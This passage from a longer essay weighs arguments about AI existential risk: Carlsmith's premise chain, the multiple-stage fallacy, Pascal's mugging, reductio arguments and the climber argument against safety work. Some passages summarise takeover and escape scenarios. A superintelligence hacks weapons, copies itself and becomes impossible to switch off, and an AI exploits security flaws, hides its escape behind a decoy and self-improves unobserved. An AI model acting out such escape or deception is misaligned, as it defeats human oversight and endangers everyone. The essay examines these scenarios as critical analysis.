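The chain separates claims that a slogan such as "AI will seek power, so it will take over" combines. It also shows where other forces could prevent a takeover. Carlsmith gives the third premise only 40%, partly because he expects ordinary testing to expose many problems, and because regulation and legal liability would discourage companies from using a doubtful system. The fifth premise moves from serious harm to total harm. A trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but far less than losing control of the world, and people who had just suffered such damage might finally act to prevent more.

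Small changes in the factors greatly change the answer. Adding 10 percentage points to each (and raising the last to 100%) gives nearly 13%, while subtracting 10 points from each gives 1.6%. Carlsmith's high and low guesses gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, partly with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

A reader can also update the chain as events settle its early premises. Someone who now thinks the first two have come true, and doesn't change the probabilities of the other four, gets about 10%.

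### Can enough steps make anything look improbable?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that calculations like this one tend to come out much too low. He calls the error the "multiple-stage fallacy". Almost any claim can be made to look improbable if it is split into enough steps. According to his colleague Harms, Yudkowsky has three mistakes in mind. People don't raise their estimates of the later steps enough after assuming the earlier ones, they forget that there may be other routes to the same outcome, and they prefer middling probabilities, so each added step lowers the total.

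The standard example dates from 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. With a 50% chance of passing each stage, Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the nomination. His victory doesn't prove that estimate wrong, since unlikely things happen. But a candidate who survives three stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start. If Trump had been equally likely to be a strong candidate with a 90% chance at each stage or a weak one with a 10% chance, his overall chance would have been 27%.

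Nate Soares, also of MIRI, makes the same objection to Carlsmith. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he points out that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2^*n*. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares's own figures for a three-step version of the argument are 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%.

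Carlsmith had anticipated part of this objection and worked out the three-step version himself. Using chances of 65%, 35% and 20%, he again got about 5%, but the agreement is weak evidence because he chose the numbers to be consistent. Soares tried the opposite test. He quickly estimated all six steps and got 69% instead of 77%, which he took as a sign that he too underestimates when he splits a claim into more steps.

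Soares also objects that Carlsmith treats catastrophe as the outcome that requires several things all to happen. One could equally say that humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously. If the probabilities of these conditions are 50%, 75% and 60%, which Soares offers only as an illustration, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith replies that survival doesn't strictly require all three, since a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem, for example, whereas AI systems can hardly take over if nobody has built them.

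This reply seems right, and it suggests how to tell a real chain from an artificial one. Carlsmith's example of a real chain is the prediction that you will win the lottery and soon after be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. All of those things have to happen, and none makes the next much more likely. The chain about AI is less clear-cut. How hard it is to make AI safe has little to do with when it arrives, but Carlsmith concedes that his fourth and fifth premises may be more closely linked than he had allowed. An AI system able to do a trillion dollars of damage may not be far from one able to do much worse.

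### Adding up the routes

When several routes lead to the same end, the chances of the routes have to be combined. For independent routes with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

Ten independent routes at 5% each therefore make 40%.

Harms presses this point against the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 2.6%. The blogger gave a 90% chance that people will build superintelligent AI, 30% that normal training fails to make it safe, 30% that better methods also fail, 40% that no near-miss persuades people to shut it down, and 80% that it is then able to defeat humanity. Harms answers that a perfectly obedient AI could also kill everyone if its owner told it to. The blogger had put the risk from misuse at 8%, so if the two kinds of disaster don't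 overlap, the total is already 10.6%.

Adding up the probabilities of many imaginable routes to disaster, at a few per cent each, can make it look nearly certain, which is as misleading as making it look impossible by multiplying the probabilities of many required steps. If all ten routes in the earlier example depend on someone building superintelligent AI, and the chance of that is only 20%, their combined probability cannot exceed 20%, no matter how many more such routes are added.

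Harms gives an example in which splitting up a claim exaggerates the danger. To survive superintelligent AI for a century, humanity has to survive it in each of 100 years. A forecaster who knows nothing about the year 2093 might think a 99% chance of surviving that year is suitably modest. But if the chance is 99% for every year, the chance of catastrophe within the century is 63%.

Bentham's Bulldog knew of the multiple-stage fallacy and replied that he had considered each step assuming the earlier safeguards had failed. Harms doubts that Bentham's Bulldog imagined those circumstances fully enough. Harms is criticizing his estimates, since the rule for multiplying probabilities is a theorem and applies to optimists and pessimists alike.

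### Throwing away what you know

Some arguments have few steps but lose information along the way. *MIRI’s “The Problem” hinges on diagnostic dilution* gives a comic example, which concludes that a stranger very probably has more than a million children because the number of children can be stored as a 32-bit whole number, and almost all such numbers are above a million. This is "diagnostic dilution", which means replacing what we know with something vaguer that follows from it and drawing a conclusion from the vaguer description alone.

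Chaining inferences is often harmless. If Bob is a doctor, he can prescribe medicines, so he can probably prescribe the weight-loss drug Ozempic. But if Bob is a vet, he can also prescribe medicines, and the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion. Suppose 95 out of 100 people who can prescribe medicines are doctors and 5 are vets. The rule that people who can prescribe medicines can prescribe Ozempic is then right 95% of the time, but it is always wrong about vets.

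The essay finds this fault in MIRI's case for expecting disaster, though it admits that its version of the case is a caricature. In this version, an AI that can build football stadiums by itself will behave as though it has goals, since it must deal with unreliable suppliers and negotiate with planners. Things that pursue goals often try to eliminate threats, so the stadium builder will probably try to do the same, and the threats may include us. This conclusion is drawn from a general claim about things that pursue goals, without taking into account that this one builds stadiums. When we imagine its work in detail, it has to negotiate a great deal, but it doesn't have to eliminate anybody.

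One reader replied with a piece of algebra. Let X be what we know, Y the vaguer description, and A the conclusion. Since everything that fits X also fits Y,

P(X | Y) ≤ P(not A | Y) / P(not A | X).

In the medical example, the right-hand side is 5% divided by 100%, so vets can make up at most 5% of prescribers. A conclusion that is nearly certain for a broad class can fail badly only for cases that are rare within it. The reader argued that AI systems doing long and complicated work are typical goal-seekers, so treating them as such loses little. The essay's author answered that the ways of completing any one task make up a tiny part of the class of imaginable goal-seekers.

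The dispute is therefore about which class to use, and algebra can't settle that. Other readers objected that stadiums are too easy an example, because people already know how to build them and can check the result, and the work comes to an end. An AI told to maximise a stadium's income forever, they argued, would have more reason to want control of the economy. The author insisted that this assumes too much, because he had supposed only that the AI builds stadiums, not that it *wants* to.

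MIRI could repair the argument with evidence that training an AI to do long tasks tends to give it the other habits of a determined goal-seeker. Without that evidence, the argument lacks the assumption that connects its premise to its conclusion. People who dismiss the danger often make the same mistake. They observe that AI is a technology and that most scares about technology have proved overblown, but leave out whatever makes AI different from looms and microwave ovens.

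### Options that nobody thought of

Treating a list of possibilities as complete is another way to lose information. *The Most Common Bad Argument In These Parts*, an essay on an internet forum, calls this "exhaustive free association". Someone rules out A, B, C and D, cannot think of anything else, and concludes that there are no other possibilities.

The essay's main example is a group of superforecasters who gave less than a 1% chance that AI would kill everyone. According to the essay, they considered pandemics, nuclear war and chemical weapons and decided that none was likely to reach everyone, but they didn't consider an AI that takes over industry and heats the atmosphere to 150°C as a by-product. A participant in the tournament disputes this, saying that most of the superforecasters never got as far as listing methods because they couldn't see how AI would become powerful enough for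 the question to arise. If he is right, the example fails, though he adds that these forecasters were still relying on what they could imagine.

Ruling out a list of possibilities is sound when the list can be shown to be complete, as in a mathematical proof that reduces a problem to 523 cases and checks them all. It is also useful when the list is incomplete, provided that one reserves some probability for unlisted possibilities. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% chance of catastrophe, and thinks that the methods on her list account for 8 percentage points and unknown methods for 2. If she then rules out every method on the list, the remaining chance is 2/92, or about 2%, which is less than a quarter of the original risk.

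The size of the remainder is hard to judge. One reader suggests listing the things that human life depends on, such as farmland, clean water and a temperate atmosphere, rather than disasters that have killed many people before, and then asking whether an AI could take each of them away. This list is more likely to be complete, because biologists know much more about what people need than anyone knows about the plans of a superintelligent machine.

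The same caution applies to pessimists. Harms explains that he, Yudkowsky and Soares are so pessimistic because they spent years looking for a way to make superintelligent AI safe and did not find one. Their failure is evidence that the problem is hard, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely they were to find a solution if one existed. A few dozen people working before the relevant systems had been built could easily have missed one.

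### Can people break the chain?

Carlsmith's fifth premise allows for people stepping in before the worst happens. Some critics think that this possibility is enough to dispose of the whole worry. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call their reasoning the "checkpoints for intervention" argument and assemble it from remarks in books and the press. The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the threat of an all-powerful malevolent computer is "don't build one". The computer scientist Blake Richards and his co-writers add that a superintelligence would need people to supply its power and chips until the whole economy ran without human workers, which is a long way off. And Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn it off. (By 2023 he had come to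 see AI as an existential risk, mainly through misuse.)

In the version that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct, a dangerous superintelligence has to pass several checkpoints. People must build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, let it access weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off. They can intervene at each checkpoint, so they can prevent the catastrophe.

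That conclusion is modest, and many people who worry about AI accept it, since they would hardly campaign for safeguards they thought were futile. It is reassuring only if "people can stop it" is taken to mean "people will stop it". Five independent checkpoints that each have a 50% chance of working would let disaster through about 3% of the time. But the same conditions may affect whether all five work. If governments and companies cooperate in half of possible futures, so that each checkpoint works 90% of the time, and compete in the other half, so that each works only 10% of the time, disaster gets through in about 30% of cases.

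Swoboda and colleagues put little trust in the checkpoints that come after superintelligence. By definition, a superintelligent system would greatly outperform people in virtually every field, including persuasion and planning. They argue that it could earn money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems, copy itself to many places, and make itself so essential to power grids that switching it off would wreck society. But the definition alone doesn't show that it would succeed. As Carlsmith notes, a system could be better than any human and still be unable to do everything that physics permits. Scientific experiments take time, chip factories cost billions of dollars, and defenders would have AI systems of their own.

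Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before superintelligence more promising, but it requires people to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and agree not to build it. New abilities have sometimes appeared in AI models without warning. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company joined. Even the pauses of 2026 were decisions by individual companies about their own work.

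Carlsmith and Soares disagree about how people would respond to a serious warning. Soares cites the coronavirus pandemic. It cost some $10 trillion, yet he expected governments to keep permitting risky research on viruses. Carlsmith finds the example fairly compelling but points to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that turned whole countries away from nuclear power. If an AI killed 50 million people before anyone got it under control, he would expect research bans and even threats of war against countries that broke them. Soares agrees that such a disaster might be enough, but thinks an AI that could kill 50 million people could probably kill everyone. Their examples suggest that the response depends on how visible the harm is and how many people profit from carrying on, and AI has far more money behind it than virus research.

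### From "not zero" to "nothing else matters"

Even if all these objections make the chance of catastrophe tiny, some people argue that it should still govern everything we do because the loss would be so vast. They rely on expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability. The archive used the same method for the resident weighing up street cameras. Under this method, there is a limit to what we should give up to prevent a risk, unless the possible loss is infinite.

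The classic case is Blaise Pascal's wager, from the seventeenth century. Pascal argued that if God exists, believers gain infinite happiness. Any chance above zero, multiplied by infinity, is infinite, so it is worth giving up every finite pleasure to believe. One objection is that another god might reward unbelievers, which would give unbelief an infinite expected value too. The philosopher Alan Hájek has also pointed out that someone who decides to believe only if a die lands on six has an infinite expected gain, and so does someone who goes out for a beer and might be converted on the way home. If every course of action has infinite expected value, the calculation gives no reason to choose one over another.

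The blog post *Smuggled Infinities* finds the same reasoning in modern politics, where activists treat a harm or benefit as unlimited without admitting it. Its examples include climate change, pandemics and the early hopes for the internet. On AI, it finds the mistake in both those who would stop research whatever the consequences and those who promise a utopia of unlimited intelligence. It recommends watching for religious language such as "salvation" and "abyss", but people can also use such words about risks they have measured carefully. A more reliable test is to replace the infinite stake with a large finite number and see whether the conclusion still holds.

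Finite rewards can cause trouble too. Yudkowsky invented a problem called Pascal's mugging, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom later turned into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a magical reward. You think the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a trillion, so he offers you something worth ten trillion wallets. The expected value of handing yours over is then ten wallets. However sceptical you are, he can name a reward large enough to outweigh your doubt.

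One way out is to believe him less the more he promises. If the chance that he will pay *N* wallets is never more than 1 in 1,000*N*, the expected gain never exceeds a thousandth of a wallet. This fits common sense, since it is easier to promise a larger number than to deliver it. But it assumes that the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, and someone who thinks it falls more slowly still has the problem.

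**Bounded utility** puts a ceiling on how good or bad anything can be. If no reward is worth more than a billion wallets, you can refuse to hand over your wallet for any offer whose chance is below one in a billion. But a ceiling can also favour saving far fewer people. Suppose the value of saving *N* lives is *N*/(*N* + 1,000,000), which climbs towards 1 but never reaches it. Saving 99 million people for certain is then worth 0.99, while a 99% chance of saving all 8 billion is worth only 0.9899, so under this rule it is better to save the 99 million. Hardly anyone who cares about human lives would agree. With a higher ceiling, the same problem arises at larger numbers.

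Some philosophers are willing to accept fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a vast gain can outweigh a certain good. Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that rejecting it leads to worse problems. A simplified version of the argument starts with saving one life for certain. A 99% chance of saving ten would surely be better, and a 98% chance of saving a hundred better still. Each further step cuts the chance by 1% of its current value and multiplies the lives by ten. After 2,000 steps, the chance is about one in 540 million, and the number of lives has 2,001 digits. If each step is an improvement and improvements add up, the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain.

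The argument has the same structure as the one that took a safe speed from 20 to 70 mph. Everyone knew that the speed argument's conclusion was false, so one of its steps had to be wrong, but people disagree about whether the conclusion here is false. Anyone who rejects it has to say either that at some point a slight fall in probability outweighs any increase in the number of lives, however large, or that a series of improvements can leave us worse off. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that every theory must accept one of these options or fanaticism, and all three look bad. People can therefore defend the fanatical conclusion, but it is a mistake to reach it without noticing that it needs a defence.

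### Is worry about AI a case of Pascal's mugging?

Critics often say that worry about AI rests on a tiny chance of vast loss, but most of the people they criticise think the chance is much larger. Carlsmith's estimate of the risk is above 10% and Soares's is 77%. Even Bentham's Bulldog, who considers himself an optimist, compares his 2.6% unfavourably with the risk of dying in a car accident. *Smuggled Infinities* mentions an activist, presumably Yudkowsky, who would allow air strikes on data centres. In 2023 he proposed that countries enforce an international ban on the most advanced AI, with such strikes if necessary, because he thinks disaster is nearly certain without a ban. If he is wrong, it is because his probability is much too high, which remarks about infinity don't address.

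Many AI researchers also put the chance of an AI catastrophe well above the tiny chances in Pascal's mugging. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%.

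These are opinions, and there are good reasons to doubt them. Most of the researchers invited did not reply, and people who build AI have no special training in forecasting. The answers are also inconsistent. A different group answered the same question with the added detail that the disaster would come from people's inability to control AI, and their median was higher, at 10%. That detail should if anything have lowered the figure, but it may have made the disaster easier to imagine, as the middle step did in the story of Dan's spending. The survey is also three years old, and the systems that caused the incidents of 2026 did not exist when the researchers answered.

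The superforecasters whom the essay on free association criticises were much less worried. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% among AI specialists. But 0.38% is one in 263, and people insure their homes against fires that are less likely than that. With a population of 8 billion, the expected loss is about 30 million lives at 0.38% and 400 million at 5%. Neither figure relies on an infinite stake or on counting people who haven't been born.

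The charge is more convincing against particular ways of reducing the risk. A catastrophe may have a 5% chance of happening while a given law has only a small chance of preventing it. If the law removes a thousandth of the risk, it has a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe and saves 400,000 lives in expectation, which is still a strong case for it. But if someone claims that a donation lowers the risk by one part in a trillion, the calculation depends on a number nobody can estimate. The reduction might as easily be one part in a quadrillion, or the money might speed up the technology and do harm.

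Finite stakes also limit how much we should sacrifice to reduce a risk. On these figures, a measure that removed the whole 5% risk but was certain to kill 500 million people would do more harm than good. Justifying it would require counting the people who might live in the future. There could be many trillions of them, so even a small chance of preventing extinction would then outweigh almost anything we could do for people alive today. Whether to count them this way is a serious ethical question, and the answer has to be argued for openly. Anyone who counts them also has to consider that the measure might itself endanger the future, for example by starting a nuclear war, and that abandoning AI might leave humanity less able to survive some other disaster.

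## Reductio ad absurdum, sound and unsound

Many people find the conclusion of Wilkinson's argument for fanaticism absurd, and some take the absurdity as proof that one of the argument's steps is wrong. They are using a reductio ad absurdum, which refutes a claim P by assuming that P is true, showing that Q would then have to be true, and rejecting P because Q is a contradiction or plainly false.

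Teachers often present Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes as a reductio ad absurdum. The proof starts from the assumption that some finite list contains every prime. Multiplying all the primes on the list together and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them, so none of them divides it exactly. But every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so at least one prime is missing from the list. This contradicts the assumption, so no such list exists.

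The proof also uses the fact that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. If that were doubtful, the contradiction would show only that either it or the assumption of a complete list of primes was false. Mathematicians can prove such facts separately. Everyday arguments also rely on bridging assumptions, which are often more doubtful than the claim being challenged.

An informal reductio can fail because the absurd result doesn't follow from the view being criticized. Suppose a councillor wants to cut a street's speed limit from 30 mph to 20 because it will save lives. An opponent replies that a limit of 5 mph would save even more, so she ought to want that too. This would refute someone who thought that saving a life justifies any delay. The councillor thinks only that the lives saved are worth a slightly longer journey, so she can reject the 5 mph limit without contradicting herself.

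A reductio can also fail because the result is surprising but true. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel entered a competition at the French Academy of Sciences with a theory that light is a wave. Siméon Poisson, one of the judges, calculated that if Fresnel was right, there would be a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow. He thought this absurd. Another judge, François Arago, did the experiment and found the spot. Poisson had done the calculation correctly, but he had no measurement to support his belief that the spot wasn't there.

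### From "some risk" to "certain doom"

The easiest way to derive an absurdity from a modest claim is to exaggerate the claim first. The reductio then becomes a straw man, because it refutes something the opponent never said.

| What somebody holds | Exaggerated version | Absurd result |
|---|---|---|
| AI has some chance of causing a catastrophe | AI is certain to kill everyone | Nobody should save for retirement |
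| The most powerful AI models need some rules | Governments should ban all AI | Spam filters would be illegal |
| AI will probably turn out well | Nothing can go wrong with AI | Companies needn't test their models |

The results in the last column are good reasons to reject the exaggerated versions, but they have no bearing on the claims in the first column.

Some people do hold the extreme version, so a critic has to check whose view it is. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break guests' statements about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast into separate premises. One guest, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, said that controlling superintelligent AI is fundamentally impossible. Refuting "certain doom" is a fair reply to him, or very nearly so, but it doesn't answer Carlsmith, who never claims that catastrophe is certain.

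Another guest, the computer scientist Yann LeCun, called "AI doomer" scenarios implausible. According to the breakdown, he thinks these scenarios assume that superintelligence will appear suddenly and that intelligence brings a desire to dominate, and he rejects both assumptions. His objection works against anyone who relies on them, but Carlsmith's six premises depend on neither, since in them power is a means to other goals. The language models added the assumption about domination as something LeCun had left unsaid, so he may not have meant to attribute it to everyone who worries about AI.

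LeCun's critics can exaggerate his position too. He expects society to keep improving its safeguards as AI becomes more capable, so refuting the view that AI needs no safeguards doesn't refute him.

In 1,072 pairs of conflicting arguments about extinction, Truong and colleagues traced 17% of the disagreements to a difference over definitions, although definitions made up less than 4% of the premises. This suggests that people on opposite sides are sometimes discussing different claims. The figure is rough, because language models did the sorting and the pairs came from only 69 arguments, each of which appeared many times. Before attempting a reductio, a critic can guard against refuting the wrong claim by stating the opponent's view in words the opponent would accept.

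### One side's refutation is the other's discovery

Two people can agree that P implies Q and still draw opposite conclusions. Someone who is sure of P will conclude that Q is true (*modus ponens*), while someone who is sure that Q is false will conclude that P is false (*modus tollens*). Poisson argued against the wave theory by calculating that it implied the bright spot. After Arago saw the spot, supporters of the theory could use the same calculation as evidence for it.

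Probability puts a limit on how far the two sides can differ. If P implies Q, then Q is true whenever P is, so

P(P) ≤ P(Q).

Suppose a woman is 70% sure of P and only 10% sure of Q, and then learns that P implies Q. She can lower her confidence in P to 10%, raise her confidence in Q to 70%, or move both to the same value in between. To be consistent, she has to change at least one of these beliefs, but which one she should change depends on which has better evidence. In Euclid's proof, the assumption implies a contradiction, which has no chance of being true, so we have to reject the assumption.

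The bridging assumption also matters here. If the woman is only 60% sure that P implies Q, her confidence in Q must be at least 30%, because her 30% doubt about P and 40% doubt about the implication add up, as they did for the speed limits. If she is only 40% sure of the implication, the minimum is 10%, and she needn't change her mind about anything. So someone who finds P convincing but Q absurd should closely examine whether P implies Q before giving up either view.

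### The climber who is bound to fall

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that because AI is dangerous, we shouldn't try to make it safe. They start with a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is 4 feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones. It would therefore be wrong to give it to her.

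They apply the same reasoning to AI:

1. AI will suffer a safety failure at some point.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect things to be.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails than it would be without them.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

The conclusion is that we shouldn't provide AI safety measures. "Failure" here means an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. LeCun's objection to sudden scenarios doesn't affect the argument, because the argument doesn't require superintelligence to arrive suddenly.

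If the argument also showed that surgeons shouldn't sterilise their instruments, we could dismiss it at once. Cappelen and colleagues reply that sterilising a scalpel doesn't make it more dangerous later, and that locking a door doesn't create more powerful burglars. Maintenance checklists may have helped airlines move to larger aircraft, whose crashes kill more people, but the benefits of air travel clearly outweigh that harm. They add that the argument would be stronger if we were moving towards vehicles that carried millions of people.

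The conclusion depends mostly on failure being certain. Suppose AI has a power of 1 in its first year and gains 1 each year after that, and the harm from the first failure equals AI's power at the time. The yearly chance of failure is 20% without safety measures and 10% with them. The table gives the expected harm from the first failure, depending on how long the danger lasts.

| How long the danger lasts | Without safety measures | With safety measures |
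|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 10 years | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 20 years | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| Forever | 5.0 | 10.0 |

If the danger lasts forever, failure is certain and the safety measures double the expected harm. But if the danger ends within 12 years, perhaps because researchers have solved the underlying problem, the measures reduce the expected harm, since they give us a better chance of getting through without a failure. The last row supports the climber argument, and the top two rows support common sense.

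Cappelen and colleagues discuss this kind of reply, which they call optimism. They argue that avoiding failure altogether would require safety to improve faster than danger grows, and that this is unlikely for three reasons. First, safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, such as regulators and switches that cut the power. Second, safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, just as hitting a bullseye is harder than hitting the board, while causing damage takes no such precision. Third, AI might help with safety as it becomes more powerful, but its capacity for harm would grow too, and even a brief period in which the danger exceeded the safeguards could be enough for disaster.

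These points make perfect safety doubtful, but they don't make failure certain. If the yearly risk started at 20% and halved every year, the chance of ever having a failure would be only about 35%, even though no year would be perfectly safe. Halving the risk every year might be extremely difficult, but that supports only the claim that we may fail, not premise 1, which is that we *will* fail.

Another reply is mitigation, which accepts that the climber will fall and puts a net under her. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing an antiviral drug against a virus that we know an AI will release. They doubt that it could cope with the worst disasters, because repairing damage is usually harder than causing it, and deaths can't be reversed. Mitigation can also make the timing of a failure less predictable, which can increase the expected harm. If harm grows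 with the square of time, a failure certain to come in year 5 does 25 units of harm. A failure equally likely to come in year 1 or year 9 does 41 units on average, though the average date is the same.

They concede that some measures both prevent falls and soften them. For example, handles fixed to the rock help the climber get higher, but she can also grab them on the way down. In that case a higher fall needn't be worse, and premise 2 may be false.

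The remaining replies, which they call holism, look beyond the first failure. In one of their examples, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack much bigger, because the town is now hit first, but it would be absurd to let the village die for that reason. This is a sound reductio of the idea that we should always try to keep the first disaster small. Cappelen and colleagues accept the verdict about the village, but they doubt that AI is similar. We can't be sure that the later disasters will happen whatever we do, and an early disaster might lead people to prevent them. Safety measures might also attract investment and bring the final disaster forward.

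A holist can also argue that people learn more from a bad failure than from a mild one, so a worse first failure may save lives later. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse. That answer assumes each climb is like the last, which a holist who expects people to learn would deny. But the holist still has to show that people need a catastrophe to learn, and the reaction to Three Mile Island suggests that they don't.

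Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion. They find the argument hard to answer and "somewhat disturbing", and they want people who work on AI safety to say which reply they rely on. They add that anyone persuaded by the argument might support banning certain kinds of AI research, restricting hardware, or moving away from certain kinds of safety work.

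The option of a ban shows how the same puzzle can lead readers to opposite conclusions. One reader finds it absurd to give up on safety and rejects a premise, while another accepts all four and concludes that the climber should come down. Premise 3 is true of chalk, which helps her climb, but false of any measure that stops the climb. So even if the argument works against safety measures that let AI become more powerful, it does not work against halting the growth of that power.

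### All-powerful and stupid

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, another of Fridman's guests, argued that fears of extinction from AI are self-contradictory because the AI they describe is both all-powerful and stupid. An AI that outwits everyone on Earth in order to make paperclips seems to fit that description. If the fear required a machine to be both supremely intelligent and unintelligent, his argument would be a decisive reductio.

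In a revision of September 2026, Truong and colleagues set his charge beside Yudkowsky's account of how an AI might escape, in which every step requires skill rather than stupidity. Companies train AI systems on computers connected to the internet, so a capable enough system could find security flaws and get out through them. It would prefer this to asking a person to copy it, since asking is slow and might raise the alarm. It could then hide its escape, leave a decoy behind, and improve itself unobserved until it was able to kill everyone.

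Andreessen's argument therefore needs the assumption that anything with a foolish goal must be bad at achieving it. The usual reply is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that capability and goals can vary independently. "Stupid" can mean having a goal that we think is worthless or being unable to work out how to reach it, and only the second conflicts with being powerful. "All-powerful" is also an exaggeration, since Yudkowsky's AI only has to be able to defeat people.

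The charge succeeds against one version of the fear. Suppose someone predicts that an AI told to end cancer will kill every patient because it misunderstands the instruction. An AI that can deceive its operators must understand people fairly well, so it would presumably know that they didn't mean this. The pessimist can defend the prediction with Dung's distinction between understanding and caring, but would then need evidence about what training makes AI systems pursue.

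A story without contradictions can still be unlikely. As Truong and colleagues reconstruct it, Yudkowsky's conclusion is about an AI that is already misaligned, and the steps of the escape don't show that anyone will build one. Andreessen also complained that claims about extinction can't be tested. Researchers can test some of Yudkowsky's steps, such as whether an AI finds security flaws, but nobody can safely test the last one. Truong and colleagues don't judge who is right, and they worked from summaries of the conversations, so both men might want to correct the wording.

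### Must a pessimist favour violence?

Some critics argue that anyone who really expects AI to kill everyone must favour violence to stop it. Since violence is abhorrent, they say, the expectation must be wrong or insincere.

This confuses a forecast with a decision. Suppose a patient will die without a new heart, and a surgeon may do anything to save a patient. It follows that the surgeon may kill a healthy visitor for his heart. That conclusion is monstrous, so we reject the rule about surgeons rather than conclude that the patient will recover. Similarly, even if a belief in extinction and some moral rule together implied that violence was right, the wrongness of violence would be a reason to reject the rule, but it wouldn't be evidence about AI.

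The argument also depends on the assumption that violence would work. Suppose a pessimist gives extinction a 50% chance and thinks that an attack on one company would raise it to 51%, because rival companies would carry on and the public would stop listening to anyone who wanted regulation. With 8 billion people alive, that extra percentage point means 80 million more expected deaths. Her reason to oppose the attack gets stronger the more she thinks is at stake.

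Yampolskiy is a counterexample to the claim that pessimists must favour violence. He thinks catastrophe is unavoidable if development continues, and that preventing it would take a global pause, which he doesn't expect. Truong and colleagues list 31 premises for him, and none is a call for violence.

Andreessen made a version of the charge in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He wrote that people who fear AI want a precautionary policy that may require a great deal of violence and death, and he mentioned air strikes on data centres. He was referring to the ban Yudkowsky had proposed in *Time* a few months earlier. Yudkowsky had already answered such critics in a note added to his article. He said that he had called for law and a treaty, that all laws ultimately rest on force, and that he had been frank about what this could require so that honest opponents could argue it wasn't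 worth it.

Yudkowsky's reply addresses the suggestion that he wanted private attacks, but it doesn't answer a real objection to his policy. In the article, he accepted some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban, and a critic can reasonably say that this risk is too high, or that the threat would make war more likely than he thinks. Someone who shares his forecast of extinction could still reject the air strikes, for example because she thinks the ban would collapse once countries began bombing each other.

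### Coffee and other false alarms

People who want to reassure others about AI often list past scares that proved unfounded, such as the one over coffee, which rulers and sellers of alcohol once denounced as a danger to society. The implied reductio is that if we should believe warnings about new things, we should have believed the warnings about coffee, and that conclusion is absurd.

Alexander examines this argument in the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), an audio version of one of his essays. He has trouble seeing how a false alarm about coffee is supposed to bear on AI. It proves that some warnings are false, which hardly anyone disputes. He points out that plenty of prophecies of mass death have come true, citing the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. One could object that few people saw these coming long in advance,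 but if that makes us distrust long-range predictions, we should also distrust the prediction that AI will be safe.

Stated as a rule, the argument proves too much, meaning the same reasoning would also lead to conclusions we know are false. In the early twentieth century, someone could have listed the false alarms about coffee and concluded that asbestos and lead in petrol were harmless, but the doctors who warned about both were right.

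A more careful version uses the share of past scares that were justified as a starting estimate. Suppose that 2 out of 100 comparable scares about technology turned out to be justified. If we know nothing else about a new scare, we should give it a 2% chance of being justified. But we usually know more, such as whether experts on the technology share the fear. If they did in 80% of the justified cases and 5% of the others, there would be 1.6 justified scares with expert support for every 4.9 unjustified ones, so a new scare with expert support would have about a 25% chance of being justified. These numbers are invented, and a real list would be hard to compile, partly because a successful warning can look like a false alarm. Governments began phasing out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer in the late 1980s, and some people now cite the absence of a disaster as evidence that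 scientists exaggerate.

LeCun makes a better historical argument than the one about coffee. He points out that jet engines became safe through decades of small improvements and expects AI to follow a similar path. This example is more useful than a list of false alarms because engineers can explain how the engines became safe. But engineers learned partly from crashes, which was possible because each crash left the rest of the world intact. Yampolskiy thinks that a single failure of a superintelligent AI could be irreversible. If he is right, engineers couldn't learn from that failure in the same way, though they might still learn from failures of the less powerful systems that come first.

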